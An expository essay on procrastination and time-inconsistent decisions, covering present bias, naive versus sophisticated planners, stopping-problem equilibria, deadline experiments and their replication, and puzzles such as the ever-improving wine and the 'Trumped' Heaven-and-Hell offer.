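Suppose an agent can enjoy a pleasure once, on any day it likes, and values it today as follows:

| Days from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value today | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 8 |

An agent has the same preferences every day and places no value on anything more than four days away. If it is naive, it plans to act in three days, for a pleasure worth 14. The next day it makes the same comparison and again plans to act in three days, so it never acts.

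A sophisticated agent works out when it would act if it waited today. If it would act in one, two or three days, waiting is worth 11, 12 or 14, so it waits. If it would act in four days or more, waiting is worth at most 8, so it takes the 10 now. A schedule that its later selves will keep must therefore have exactly four days between acting days. If the gap were shorter, the agent would prefer to wait on an acting day, and if it were longer, it would prefer to act on one of the waiting days. The agent acts only on the first acting day, but the later ones explain why it doesn't wait.

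There are four such schedules, in which the agent acts every four days starting on day 0, 1, 2 or 3. Seen from day 0, they are worth 10, 11, 12 and 14 respectively. The agent prefers the last, but if it expects its later selves to follow one of the others, it does best to follow that one too. Correctly predicting its later choices therefore keeps the agent from delaying indefinitely, but doesn't determine which day it first acts.

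The schedules also show a gap in Loewenstein's point about credibility. A person who stops believing they will take the pleasure on any later date should take it today. But with the same doubts tomorrow, they would take it then, which makes tomorrow a credible date and gives them a reason to wait. The person must therefore doubt some later dates but not others.

An agent with no memory or clock cannot follow a schedule, but it can randomise. If it acts with a probability of about 0.4 each day, and expects to keep doing so, waiting is worth 10 on average, the same as acting now, so it has no reason to change the probability.

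### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

An agent that cares only about the next few steps might seem safe from endless delay. Waiting through all of those steps would get it nothing it cares about, so it should prefer a rule that makes it act within them. We can test this reasoning on the button, which yields t units if pressed at step t.

Suppose the agent gives full weight to the present step and the next three, and none to anything later. At step 5 it can have 5 units now or 6, 7 or 8 by waiting, so it plans to press at step 8. At step 6 it can also consider step 9, so it plans to press then instead. If it is naive, it keeps postponing and never presses. The argument for its safety assumes that it judges a rule by what the rule would actually make it do, but a naive agent judges its current plan, which always includes a press within the next three steps. The one-step look-ahead rule,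 which also never presses, is the same naive agent looking only one step ahead.

A sophisticated agent with this outlook waits if it expects to press within the next three steps, and otherwise presses now. It therefore presses at every fourth step, as in the example of the pleasure, and again four schedules are equally stable. Starting from step 1, it gets between 1 and 4 units, depending on the schedule. If it looks n steps ahead, it presses at every (n + 1)th step, and there are n + 1 stable schedules.

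The naive agent repeatedly delays because the end of its period of concern keeps moving. A fixed end, like the earlier deadline at step 100, would make it press.

### Finding a rule that later selves will keep

Strotz called the sophisticated agent's approach "consistent planning". For stopping problems, mathematicians treat the agent at each moment as a separate player in a game. *Stackelberg stopping games* (2025) defines a rule as an equilibrium if the agent never gains by departing from it at one moment and returning to it at the next.

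If there is a deadline, backward induction finds such a rule. Suppose the agent in the numerical example must enjoy its pleasure by day 30. It would act on day 30, wait on days 27 to 29 and act on day 26. Its earlier acting days are 22, 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2, so an agent that starts on day 0 acts on day 2. With a deadline of day 31 it would act on day 3, and with a deadline of day 32 it would act immediately. A later deadline can thus make the agent act earlier, even though the deadline is a month away and the agent gives no weight to anything more than four days ahead.

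Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, find that the standard solution depends on the deadline in this way, and they propose another that never moves earlier as the deadline moves later. They call a stopping time approachable if, at every moment before it, stopping at some later time, up to and including the stopping time itself, is at least as good as stopping now. Their solution is the latest approachable time. In the example, waiting one more day is worth 11 and acting now is worth 10, so before the deadline, waiting is always better than acting. Their solution is therefore to wait until the deadline, or forever if there is none. This removes the jumps but brings back the naive agent's result. On day 26, an agent that expected to wait until day 30 would be passing up 10 for something it then valued at 8.

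In *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015) look for equilibrium stopping rules by repeatedly revising a rule. The agent starts with any rule and assumes that all its later selves will follow it. At each moment, it compares stopping now with waiting for those later selves to stop. Under the new rule, the agent takes the better option, and follows the old rule if the two are equally good. It then repeats the process with the new rule. A rule that this process leaves unchanged is an equilibrium.

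Their example is a smoker who finds it harder to quit the longer they wait. If their unit of time is a year, the cost of quitting grows by about 65 percent annually, and the smoker discounts a cost s years away by dividing it by 1 + s. If quitting now costs 100, quitting in a year will cost 165, which feels like 82 today. Quitting in two years feels like 91. The smoker therefore always plans to quit in a year, never does, and suffers the full accumulated cost in a painful death.

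If the smoker now realises that they will never quit, the cost at death feels like 203 with five years left to live, so they should quit immediately. The same is true whenever more than about 2.5 years remain. This improved rule is already an equilibrium because time in the model is continuous. A smoker who waits an instant will quit an instant later, so waiting gains them nothing. For the same reason, "always stop immediately" is an equilibrium in every problem of this type. The result changes if the opportunities to stop are separate. If the smoker could quit only once a year, waiting one or two years would seem better than quitting now, but waiting three years would seem worse. Well before the end of life, the smoker would then quit at every third opportunity, much like the agent with the pleasure.

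The improvement process does not always converge. In the numerical example without a deadline, suppose the agent starts from "always wait". Since its later selves would never act, it should act today. The same reasoning applies every day, so the new rule is "always act". But if the agent will act tomorrow, waiting today is worth 11, so the next rule is "always wait" again. The process alternates between these two rules and never reaches any of the four stable schedules.

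Huang and Nguyen-Huu prove that the process reaches an equilibrium when started from the naive rule, and from many others, if weights never rise with delay and λ(s)λ(t) ≤ λ(s + t) for all delays s and t, where λ(t) is the weight at delay t relative to immediate enjoyment. The second condition holds for constant-rate discounting and for decreasing impatience, which *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time* (2017) describes as steeper discounting over intervals closer to the present. The example breaks both conditions. Its weights rise at first, from 1 for immediate enjoyment to 1.1 for one day's delay and 1.2 for two days', and 1.1 × 1.1 is 1.21, which is more than 1.2.

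Hu and Zhou imagine a naive agent that goes through the same problem repeatedly and each time expects its later selves to behave as they did in the previous round. If the problem has a deadline, the agent always becomes sophisticated. The last step is right from the start, and each round corrects at least one earlier step, so a problem with T periods takes at most T − 1 rounds.

Even when the process succeeds, its result can depend on where it starts. Huang and Nguyen-Huu consider managers who want to sell an insurance company whose reserves rise and fall at random. In one version, naive managers sell when the reserves reach 1. Any threshold from 0 to about 0.946 gives an equilibrium rule, and one round of improvement lowers the naive managers' threshold from 1 to 0.922, which is within that range. The naive managers eventually sell, so shifting preferences don't always lead to endless delay.

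*Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount* (2026) extends the search for equilibria to firms that continually adjust their effort and dividends. If paying dividends costs little, in equilibrium the firm makes the greatest effort when its funds are low and pays out when they are high. If paying dividends costs a lot, the firm makes no effort even as it approaches ruin.

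### Gamblers who cannot stop

A gambler's plans can also change because of how the gambler treats probabilities. In cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of choice under risk, people give too much weight to small chances of extreme outcomes. A gamble with a 1 percent chance of winning 99 and a 99 percent chance of losing 1 gains nothing on average. But if a gambler treats the chances as 5 and 95 percent, it seems to be worth 4.

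As a gambler wins and loses, the chance of a given outcome changes, and so does how much the gambler distorts that chance. Hu and Zhou describe a gambler who enters a casino planning to continue after gains and stop after losses. This plan limits losses and preserves a small chance of a large win, which the gambler overweights. After a few wins, the large win is more likely and the gambler overweights it less. The gambler may then do the opposite of what they planned, stopping after gains and continuing after losses.

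Huang and colleagues report two extreme results by Ebert and Strack. A naive gambler never chooses to stop if overweighting small chances of large gains affects their choices more than their dislike of losses does. However much money they have, some further gamble with a likely small loss and an unlikely larger gain looks better than leaving. A sophisticated gambler who strongly overweights small chances of large losses never starts, because they foresee that they would abandon their plan. Close to their target, they would face a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss, and they would quit.

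Ebert and Strack themselves consider these predictions unrealistic. Huang and colleagues study agents who distort probabilities in other ways and face processes with different average growth and variability. In some of these cases, both naive and sophisticated agents start, then stop when the process reaches a threshold. Probability distortion therefore leads to endless gambling only under particular assumptions about the distortion and the available gambles. In Hu and Zhou's examples, naive gamblers who distort probabilities more strongly need more rounds of observing their own behaviour before their plans match what they do.

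## An unpleasant task put off until tomorrow

People put off a kiss because they enjoy looking forward to it, but they put off chores for other reasons. Economists' best-known example of a delayed chore involves a box of clothes. The American economist George Akerlof was living in India for a year when his friend Joseph Stiglitz visited and left the box for him to send to the United States. Akerlof expected this to take a full day's work. In *Procrastination and Obedience*, Akerlof (1991) writes that every morning for over eight months he decided to send the box the next morning. He finally put it in with a shipment that another friend was sending home.

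Akerlof attributes the delay to people giving too much weight to whatever is vivid. The things he would do that day if he did not post the box seemed pressing, while those he would do several days later seemed vague. Spending that day on the box therefore always seemed worse than spending a later day on it.

In Akerlof's model, posting the box takes a day's work on any day before the end of the year, when it can go free. Suppose the day's work is valued at 100, each day that Stiglitz has his clothes is worth 1, the year has 365 days, and work feels 10 percent more burdensome if it must be done today. Posting the box at the start has a net value of 365 − 100 = 265. But posting it today feels like a loss of 110, while posting it tomorrow feels like a loss of 101, including the day without the clothes. So Akerlof waits, and the next day he makes the same comparison. After 265 days, the remaining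 use of the clothes no longer justifies a day's work, and he waits for the free shipment.

Each day's delay costs only 1, but the total is 265. If Akerlof had foreseen the delays, he would have posted the box within about ten days, since putting off the job saves him a felt cost of only 10.

### Present bias and a single task

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), describe the same behaviour using present bias. At each period t, the agent values its present and future utilities at:

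uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …)

Here δ is the steady discount factor and β is the factor for present bias. If β is 1, the agent's plans are consistent, by Strotz's theorem. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate a reversal with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but on 1 April most people would put the work off. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that Akerlof's agent has essentially these preferences. A cost that feels 10 percent larger today corresponds to a β of about 0.91.

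Asheim (2007), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, gives an example in which a task costs 1 in the period when the agent does it and brings a benefit of 5 one period later. The steady discount factor is 4/5 and β is 1/2.

| When the agent acts | Calculation | Value now |
|---|---|---|
| Now | −1 + ½ × ⅘ × 5 | 1 |
| Next period | ½ × ⅘ × (−1 + ⅘ × 5) | 1.2 |
| In two periods | ½ × (⅘)² × (−1 + ⅘ × 5) | 0.96 |
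| Never | | 0 |

Without present bias, acting now would be worth 3 and acting next period 2.4. An agent that discounts steadily never puts off an unchanging task that is worth doing, because each period of delay shrinks its net value. Present bias halves only the benefit of acting now, but it halves both the benefit and the cost of acting later. This makes a delay of one period more attractive than acting now, but steady discounting makes a delay of two periods less attractive.

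A naive agent values acting now at 1 and acting next period at 1.2, so it plans to act next period. When that period comes, it makes the same comparison and plans to act in the following one. It never acts and gets nothing, which is worse than acting at once even by its own present-biased standard.

A sophisticated agent tolerates one period of delay, since 1.2 is more than 1, but not two, since 0.96 is less than 1. It therefore expects to act in every second period, by the same reasoning as for the postponed pleasure. Under the two stable schedules, the agent does the task either immediately or one period later. Present bias therefore explains why the agent wants to wait once, but the agent waits forever only if it also has a false belief about the next period.

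The false belief also greatly increases the harm. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, show that an agent who gives in to present bias once loses at most (1 − β)/β times the disutility of the task, measured without present bias. In Asheim's example this limit is 1, but the naive agent gives in every period and loses 3.

### Four Saturdays at the cinema

In Asheim's example the task stays the same, but in many real cases it gets harder to fit in as time passes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) describe someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the person writes it, so only the missed film matters to the choice of Saturday. There is no steady discounting, and β is 1/2 for the two present-biased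 agents.

| Saturday | Value of the film | Half the value of next Saturday's film | Consistent agent | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | Writes | Waits | Waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | | Waits | Writes |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | | Waits | |
| 4 | 13 | | | Writes | |

The consistent agent misses the worst film. The naive agent would rather miss a film worth 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, than one worth 3 today. It delays again for the same reason on the next two Saturdays and misses the best film.

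The sophisticated agent reasons backwards. On the third Saturday it would go to the cinema, because that day's film is worth 8 and missing the next week's film, worth 13, would feel like losing only 6.5. So if it doesn't write the report on the second Saturday, it will miss the film worth 13. On the second Saturday that loss also feels like 6.5, which is more than the 5 it would lose by missing that day's film, so it writes the report then. Knowing this, it can safely go to the cinema on the first Saturday.

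Foresight can even make a present-biased agent act sooner than a consistent one. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday and will miss that day's televised sport, worth 3, 8 or 13 respectively. The paper brings a later reward of 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on either other day. Without present bias, the student would choose Saturday, which has a net value of 10, against 9 for Friday and 5 for Sunday. But if β is 1/2, a student who reaches Saturday will put the paper off, since writing it then is worth 9 − 8 = 1 and writing it on Sunday is worth 2.5. A sophisticated student foresees this, so on Friday they have to choose between writing it now, for 6 − 3 = 3, and writing it on Sunday, for 2.5. They write it on Friday, although they would have preferred Saturday to both.

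### When the reward comes first

Present bias has the opposite effect when the pleasant part comes first. Suppose the same person has a coupon for one of the four films and can't afford to pay for another. A consistent agent waits for the film worth 13. A naive agent plans to do the same and skips the first two films, since 13 in the future feels like 6.5. But on the third Saturday the agent takes the film worth 8, because 8 now is more than 6.5.

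The sophisticated agent does worse than the naive one. It knows that it would use the coupon on the third Saturday if it still had it. On the second Saturday, its choice would therefore be between a film worth 5 now and one worth 8 a week later, which feels like 4, so it would use the coupon then. On the first Saturday, the choice is between 3 now and 5 a week later, which feels like 2.5, so it uses the coupon immediately and sees the worst of the four films. O'Donoghue and Rabin call acting too soon "preproperation".

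"Doing It Now or Later" (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) proves that when present-biased agents choose when to do a one-time task, a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. The naive agent overestimates the benefit of waiting because it expects to behave well in the future. This optimism makes it delay an unpleasant task further, and gives it a reason to hold out for something better when the task is pleasant.

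Even a slight present bias can do great harm in this way. Suppose β is 0.9 and an agent can take a reward in any one of twenty weeks, with the reward growing by 10 percent each week. In week 19, the final reward is worth only 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the current one to the agent, so it would take the current one. A naive agent waits until then and gets 5.6 times the first week's reward, while a consistent agent waits until the end and gets 6.1 times. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the reward in week 19, so it faces the same comparison in week 18 and would take the reward then instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so it takes the smallest reward in the first week.

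The sophisticated agent's backward reasoning is correct at each step, given what the agent will do later, but the agent has no way to bind itself. If it could bind itself in the first week, it would choose to wait for the last reward, which would feel 5.5 times as large as the one on offer.

### How slight a mistake is enough

Most people are probably neither fully naive nor fully sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin point to people who join alcohol clinics or savings clubs, which makes sense only if they expect to need the restraint. But people also repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting they will have the willpower tomorrow. *Choice and Procrastination* models such people by adding a second number, β̂, the value an agent expects its β to have in all future periods. A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β, a naive agent has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive agent has a β̂ between β and 1.

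In Asheim's example, β is 0.5, but an agent with a β above 0.625 would do the task immediately. If the agent believes that its β will be 0.7 from the next period on, it expects to act in the next period, so it waits, and it repeats this mistake forever. If it believes that its β will be 0.6, it correctly expects its later selves to tolerate one period of delay, so it acts on time.

*Choice and Procrastination* gives the general rule that the agent delays forever if it expects to tolerate at least one period less of delay in the future than it does now. How wrong the agent must be about its β for this to happen depends on the task. If the benefit in Asheim's example were 7.25 instead of 5, acting now would be worth 1.9 and acting next period 1.92. An agent that expected its β to be 0.52 instead of 0.5 would always believe it would act next period, and so would never act. O'Donoghue and Rabin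 prove that for any such misjudgement, however slight, there is some task that the agent will put off forever. They also prove that for any given task, an agent whose belief is close enough to the truth will not put it off forever.

An obvious objection is that an agent would notice its broken plans. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that some learning is likely, and that it would sometimes lead a person to give up planning and just do the task. But they suspect that people learn slowly and do not carry the lesson from one situation to the next. Their results require only that the agent keeps underestimating its bias in each particular case, even if it admits to having one in general.

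### Asheim's gradual version

The schedules that keep the slightly mistaken agent from endless delay depend on its later selves all expecting to act in, say, the odd-numbered periods. Asheim finds such patterns unconvincing and assumes instead that the agent acts with the same probability in every period until it has done the task. A sophisticated agent then acts with probability 1/2. If it expects its later selves to do the same, waiting is worth 1, the same as acting now, so it has no reason to change.

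Under this assumption, any misjudgement of β leads to endless delay. An agent with β̂ = 0.6 expects its later selves to act with probability 7/8, which makes waiting worth about 1.17. It therefore waits in this period and every later one. As soon as β̂ rises above the true value, the agent goes from acting half the time to never acting, which Asheim considers a weakness of the model.

He proposes a different kind of partial naivety. His agent knows that its preferences may change but believes that, with some probability p, they will stay the same in the next period and it will carry out its present plan to do the task. In fact, they always change. The agent is sophisticated if p is 0 and naive if p is 1.

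| Believed chance that present preferences persist | Chance of acting in each period | Average delay in periods | Actual expected value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 1/6 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | Endless | 0 |

The chance of acting falls gradually as p, the probability the agent gives to its present preferences lasting, rises. This is because the agent is willing to act now only if it thinks there is no more than an even chance that it will act in the next period. When p is 0.25, the possibility that its preferences last contributes 0.25 to that chance. For the total to reach one half, the agent must expect a later self with new preferences to act with a probability of 1/3, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5.

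This version also partly answers the objection about learning. An agent with a p of 0.25 expects its preferences to change three times out of four, so it can attribute each broken plan to bad luck. But it should expect ten broken plans in a row only about 6 percent of the time, so such a run would give it good reason to lower p. Asheim acknowledges that an agent that revises its beliefs correctly will keep the same p only if it was certain of that value from the start.

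Correct beliefs keep the sophisticated agent from delaying endlessly, but choosing one act at a time still leaves it slightly worse off than choosing a policy would. Asheim (2008) calculates that an agent able to choose one probability of acting for all periods would choose about 0.72, which is worth 1.03 at every period until the task is done. An agent that chooses one act at a time can't keep to this policy, because if it expected its later selves to act with a probability of 0.72, waiting would be worth 1.11 and acting only 1.

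Asheim uses these figures to argue that partial naivety harms the agent by the standard of its own preferences at each moment. O'Donoghue and Rabin usually measure harm by setting β to 1, on the view that a person's long-run preferences are the right standard. By that standard, it is best to act at once with certainty. Asheim objects that using it means overriding the preference of the agent, who would rather wait one period whenever asked. The endless delay is a loss by both standards, so this conclusion does not depend on which of the agent's changing preferences are used to judge harm.

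### How a better option can lead to doing nothing

So far the agent has had only one task. *Choice and Procrastination* lets the agent choose one of several tasks, and finds that adding another attractive option can stop the agent from doing any of them.

Suppose a naive agent has a β of 0.6 and a steady discount factor of 0.9. An easy task costs nothing and brings a benefit of 11 in every later period. Doing it now is worth 59.4 and doing it next period is worth 53.5, so the agent does it at once. Now add a harder task that costs 40 and brings a benefit of 20 in every later period. Doing the harder task now is worth 68, which is better than doing the easy task, but doing it next period is worth 75.6. The agent therefore plans to do the harder task next period, but makes the same choice again each period and never does either task.

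This happens because the agent chooses a task by its total net benefit, which favors the harder task, but decides when to do it by comparing its cost with only one period's benefit. Waiting one period loses 10.8 in discounted benefits but reduces the perceived cost by 18.4, so the agent waits. The easy task has no cost that the agent could delay, but the agent no longer considers it because it always expects to do the better task soon.

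O'Donoghue and Rabin use the same two tasks to show that a person may procrastinate more when more is at stake. The table compares four cases, again with β = 0.6.

| Discount factor | Benefits per period (easy, hard) | Easy task now | Hard task now | Hard task next period | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11, 20 | 26.4 | 8 | 19.2 | Easy task at once |
| 0.9 | 11, 20 | 59.4 | 68 | 75.6 | Nothing |
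| 0.8 | 22, 40 | 52.8 | 56 | 57.6 | Nothing |
| 0.8 | 44, 80 | 105.6 | 152 | 134.4 | Hard task at once |

If the agent becomes more patient or the benefits double, the agent aims for a harder task and then puts it off. If the benefits double again, the agent does the harder task immediately, because waiting even one period would forfeit too much of them. Larger benefits can therefore either cause procrastination or end it.

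A sophisticated agent avoids this trap because it does something whenever its options include a task worth doing. But O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any agent with even slightly naive beliefs, some additional option would make it do nothing. In their example, a person has $10,000 to save for thirty years, and the money is in an account that pays 1 percent. An account paying 6 percent is easy to find and would grow to about $57,000. One paying 6.2 percent takes some searching and would grow to about $61,000. A person who keeps planning to search for the better account may leave the money where it is and end up with about $13,500.

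### Evidence on deadlines

Akerlof thought managers should set schedules and deadlines as well as pay people appropriately. In the theory, a person who foresees their own delay might also want to set themselves deadlines. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) tested whether people do this and whether it helps.

In a laboratory study by Ariely and Wertenbroch, participants had three weeks to proofread three texts. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day a text was late. One group was given evenly spaced deadlines, a second chose its own, and a third had only the final deadline. A consistent agent in the second group would have no reason to choose an early deadline, because it could finish early without one and avoid the risk of a penalty. Many participants chose early deadlines anyway. The second group performed better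 than the group with only a final deadline, but worse than the group with evenly spaced deadlines. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people recognise their tendency to procrastinate but only partly solve the problem when they set their own deadlines.

The finding about performance did not replicate. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, repeated the study with 124 participants, randomly assigned to the same three groups, and doubled the payments and penalties. Most participants who could set their own deadlines again did so, with about 93 percent setting a binding deadline for each of the first two texts and 89 percent for the third. These deadlines fell on average 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the end. But neither imposed nor self-set deadlines made a noticeable difference to any of the three measures of performance. *Psychological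 Science*, which had published the original study, published the replication in 2026.

Hyndman and Bisin could not copy the original experiment exactly, because Ariely and Wertenbroch no longer had the instructions. The new participants worked on a computer, and many never finished. Even those with imposed deadlines submitted only 52 percent of the texts, whereas the original article implies that everyone completed all three. But these differences affected all three groups, so they do not easily explain why the deadlines had no effect. Hyndman and Bisin chose a sample large enough to give a 90 percent chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. A nearly identical experiment with 120 people in 2024 gave almost the same results.

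Other experiments suggest that deadlines can do harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe a study by Burger and colleagues (2011), who offered participants $95 for spending 75 hours studying in a particular place over five weeks. Some participants also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. About 40 percent of this group completed the task, compared with over 60 percent of those who had only the final deadline.

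In an experiment that Bisin and Hyndman published in 2020, students earned money for each task they finished and could not submit work after a deadline. Their 2014 working paper, *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, reports strong demand for self-imposed deadlines. Yet students performed worse with deadlines than without them. Bisin and Hyndman attribute this to students putting off the work until shortly before each deadline, then running out of time because they had misjudged how hard it was.

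A deadline therefore binds the agent only weakly. It rules out acting late, but it leaves the agent free to wait until the last moment and removes the chance to do the work later under better conditions. Asheim's agent would benefit more from committing now to act in the next period, which would be worth 1.2 to it. The deadline experiments did not offer that kind of commitment, so their results are evidence against the usefulness of deadlines more than against the theory of present bias. The demand for deadlines suggests that many people are at least partly aware of their own delay, since a fully naive agent would see no point in them.

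### Why late completion does not reveal present bias

People who finish tasks late are not necessarily present-biased. The house seller in the earlier example has a good reason to wait, and someone with a chore may likewise be waiting for a day when it is easier to do. *Procrastination and Impatience* notes that some economists reserve the word "procrastination" for unplanned postponement caused by incorrect beliefs, and use "delay" when the person planned to wait and correctly predicted what they would do.

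Suppose an agent must fill in a form within three days. Each day the agent has a one in ten chance of having free time, in which case filling in the form has a disutility of 1. Otherwise the disutility is 9. The agent learns each day's disutility only that morning. The reward comes later and is the same whichever day the agent fills in the form.

A consistent agent that reaches the last day faces an average cost of 8.2. On the second day it therefore fills in the form if the cost is 1 and waits if it is 9. On the first day, waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.48, so the same rule applies. In a large group of such agents, 10 percent would finish on the first day, 9 percent on the second and 81 percent on the last. An observer might take this for typical procrastination, though every agent has followed the best possible plan.

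With a β of 1/2, agents perceive the expected cost of waiting as 3.74 on the first day and 4.1 on the second. Both values are still between 1 and 9, so naive and sophisticated agents act on the same days as consistent ones.

Paul Heidhues and Philipp Strack prove a much more general result in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2021). They assume that an agent's net benefit from finishing a task is drawn independently each period from the same distribution, and that an observer sees only when the agent finishes. Under these assumptions, the chance that an agent who has not yet finished will do so in a given period never falls as the deadline approaches, whether or not the agent is present-biased. Conversely, for any such pattern and any values of β and δ, some distribution of net benefits would produce the pattern. This holds for both sophisticated and fully naive agents.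 A last-minute rush is therefore compatible with any degree of present bias, including none.

The completion date alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. People's plans are one source of further evidence. Akerlof decided every morning to send Stiglitz's box the next day, which makes the eight months it spent in India look like procrastination rather than a sensible wait for a free shipment. Offering people different sets of options can also help. Someone who would do an easy task at once, but does nothing when a harder task is also available, is not behaving like a consistent agent, provided that the costs and benefits of the easy task have not changed.

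The same uncertainty creates a problem for an employer who wants work done promptly, but not on days when it would be unusually burdensome. *Incentives for procrastinators* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows that an employer who knows how likely each level of burden is can design incentives that make even a procrastinator act efficiently. If only the worker knows this, the employer can still get efficient behavior from consistent workers, but often not from procrastinators. The best scheme for procrastinators typically includes a penalty for delay that grows over time.

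## A wine that improves forever

Akerlof put off posting the box because a day's work seemed more of a burden today than it would tomorrow. An agent without this bias can still delay forever if the thing it is waiting for keeps getting better. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* quotes an example that the philosopher John Pollock gave in the journal *Noûs* in 1983. An ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then goes bad, so there is a best year to drink it. Pollock imagines a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" that improves forever, and asks when we should drink it.

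Suppose the owner never dies, can keep the bottle at no cost, cares only about how good the wine is when they drink it, and gets nothing from a bottle that stays shut. As with the button, the owner is right every year to think that waiting another year would be better. If they always wait for that reason, they never drink the wine, even though their ranking of the possible drinking dates never changes.

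In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) describes what he calls the optimality prescription of classical decision theory, which is to choose an action that no alternative beats in expected value. No drinking date satisfies it, because drinking the wine a year later is always better. Never drinking it doesn't satisfy the prescription either, because drinking it on any date is better. If only optimal choices are rational, the owner has no rational choice.

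### Why a limit on utility does not help

The problem does not require payoffs that grow without limit. Suppose the wine is worth 1 − (1/2)ᵗ in year t. Its value never exceeds 1, but it rises every year, so waiting another year always yields a better wine.

| Year of drinking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0 |

By year 10, the owner can gain less than 0.001 by waiting longer and would lose 0.999 by waiting forever. Yet in every year, waiting one more year is still better than stopping.

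The trouble arises because every date has a better one after it, and never drinking is worth nothing even though the value of drinking approaches 1 as the date gets later. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this kind of drop "discontinuity at infinity". If a bottle that stayed shut forever were worth 1 to its owner, never opening it would be the best policy. A plan to drink in year 1,000 is worth almost 1, yet for 999 years it requires the same conduct as a plan never to drink, and the later the planned date, the longer the two plans require the same conduct.

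A dealer could exploit this. Suppose the owner holds a voucher for drinking the wine in year 1, and the dealer will exchange any voucher for one dated a year later. The dealer charges half of what the owner gains by each exchange, so every exchange is worth making. If the dealer offers all of them within an hour, faster and faster, the owner trades away every dated voucher, pays 0.25 in total and ends up with no wine. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and they often use it to argue that certain preferences, such as the cycle among three jobs described earlier, are irrational. Bartha and colleagues point out that the preferences in cases like this one have no obvious defect. They conclude that if none of the proposed solutions works, money pump arguments are invalid.

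### A coin game that triples the stake

In another game, a player starts with a stake of 1 unit and can keep it and quit or toss a fair coin. Heads triples the stake, and tails loses it and ends the game. Whatever the stake, tossing once more and then quitting yields 1.5 times as much on average as quitting now.

| Tosses before quitting | Stake if all land heads | Chance of that | Expected payoff |
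|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 1/32 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1/1,024 | 57.7 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | About one in a million | 3,325 |
| Never quits | | 0 | 0 |

A player who always tosses loses everything with probability 1. This happens at a definite moment, after two tosses on average, and the player cannot then undo it. The wine owner's loss is different, because in year 1,000 the owner still has the bottle and can do better by opening it then than at any earlier date.

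*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020), a survey of problems in which even a highly capable AI system might choose badly, includes a harsher version. The stake starts at 2 units, heads multiplies it by some number greater than 2, and a player who throws tails on toss k also loses k units. Casper gives a naive calculation in which never quitting has infinite expected value, but it wrongly counts the growing stake as income at every toss. Only a player who quits collects the stake, so a player who never quits loses 2 units on average.

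The units in the coin game are utilities, so they already include whatever dislike of risk the player has. For a player who really values the outcomes in these proportions, one more toss is better than quitting now, provided that they quit afterwards. The objection to maximising expected value is strong if the stakes are money. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* makes it with a gambler who stakes everything on each round and wins 60 percent of the time. However good the average looks, the gambler has about half a percent chance of having any money left after ten rounds. Most people would not value 3 million dollars at three times as much as 1 million, and a player whose utility was the logarithm of their wealth would refuse any toss that might leave them with nothing.

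### A day in Hell for two in Heaven

The wine owner gives up nothing by waiting a year. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) presents a puzzle called "Trumped", in which each delay brings immediate suffering. Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. After that he will return to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of his day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts again. God repeats the offer every evening and Donald keeps accepting, so he spends eternity in Hell.

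If a day in Heaven counts as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0, stopping after n deals is worth 2n − n = n. The payoffs match the button's, except that never stopping is now worse than never starting. Casper describes a similar case where an agent has a store of utility that doubles at every step but needs a fixed amount of upkeep. If the agent never uses the store, it maintains it forever and gets nothing back.

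Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Donald's mistake is to judge each deal without asking which later deals he will accept. Today's deal is good if it is the last one he takes, but if he also accepts every later one, the days in Heaven never come. They add that the puzzle leaves out facts he would need, such as whether God will return with new offers after a refusal.

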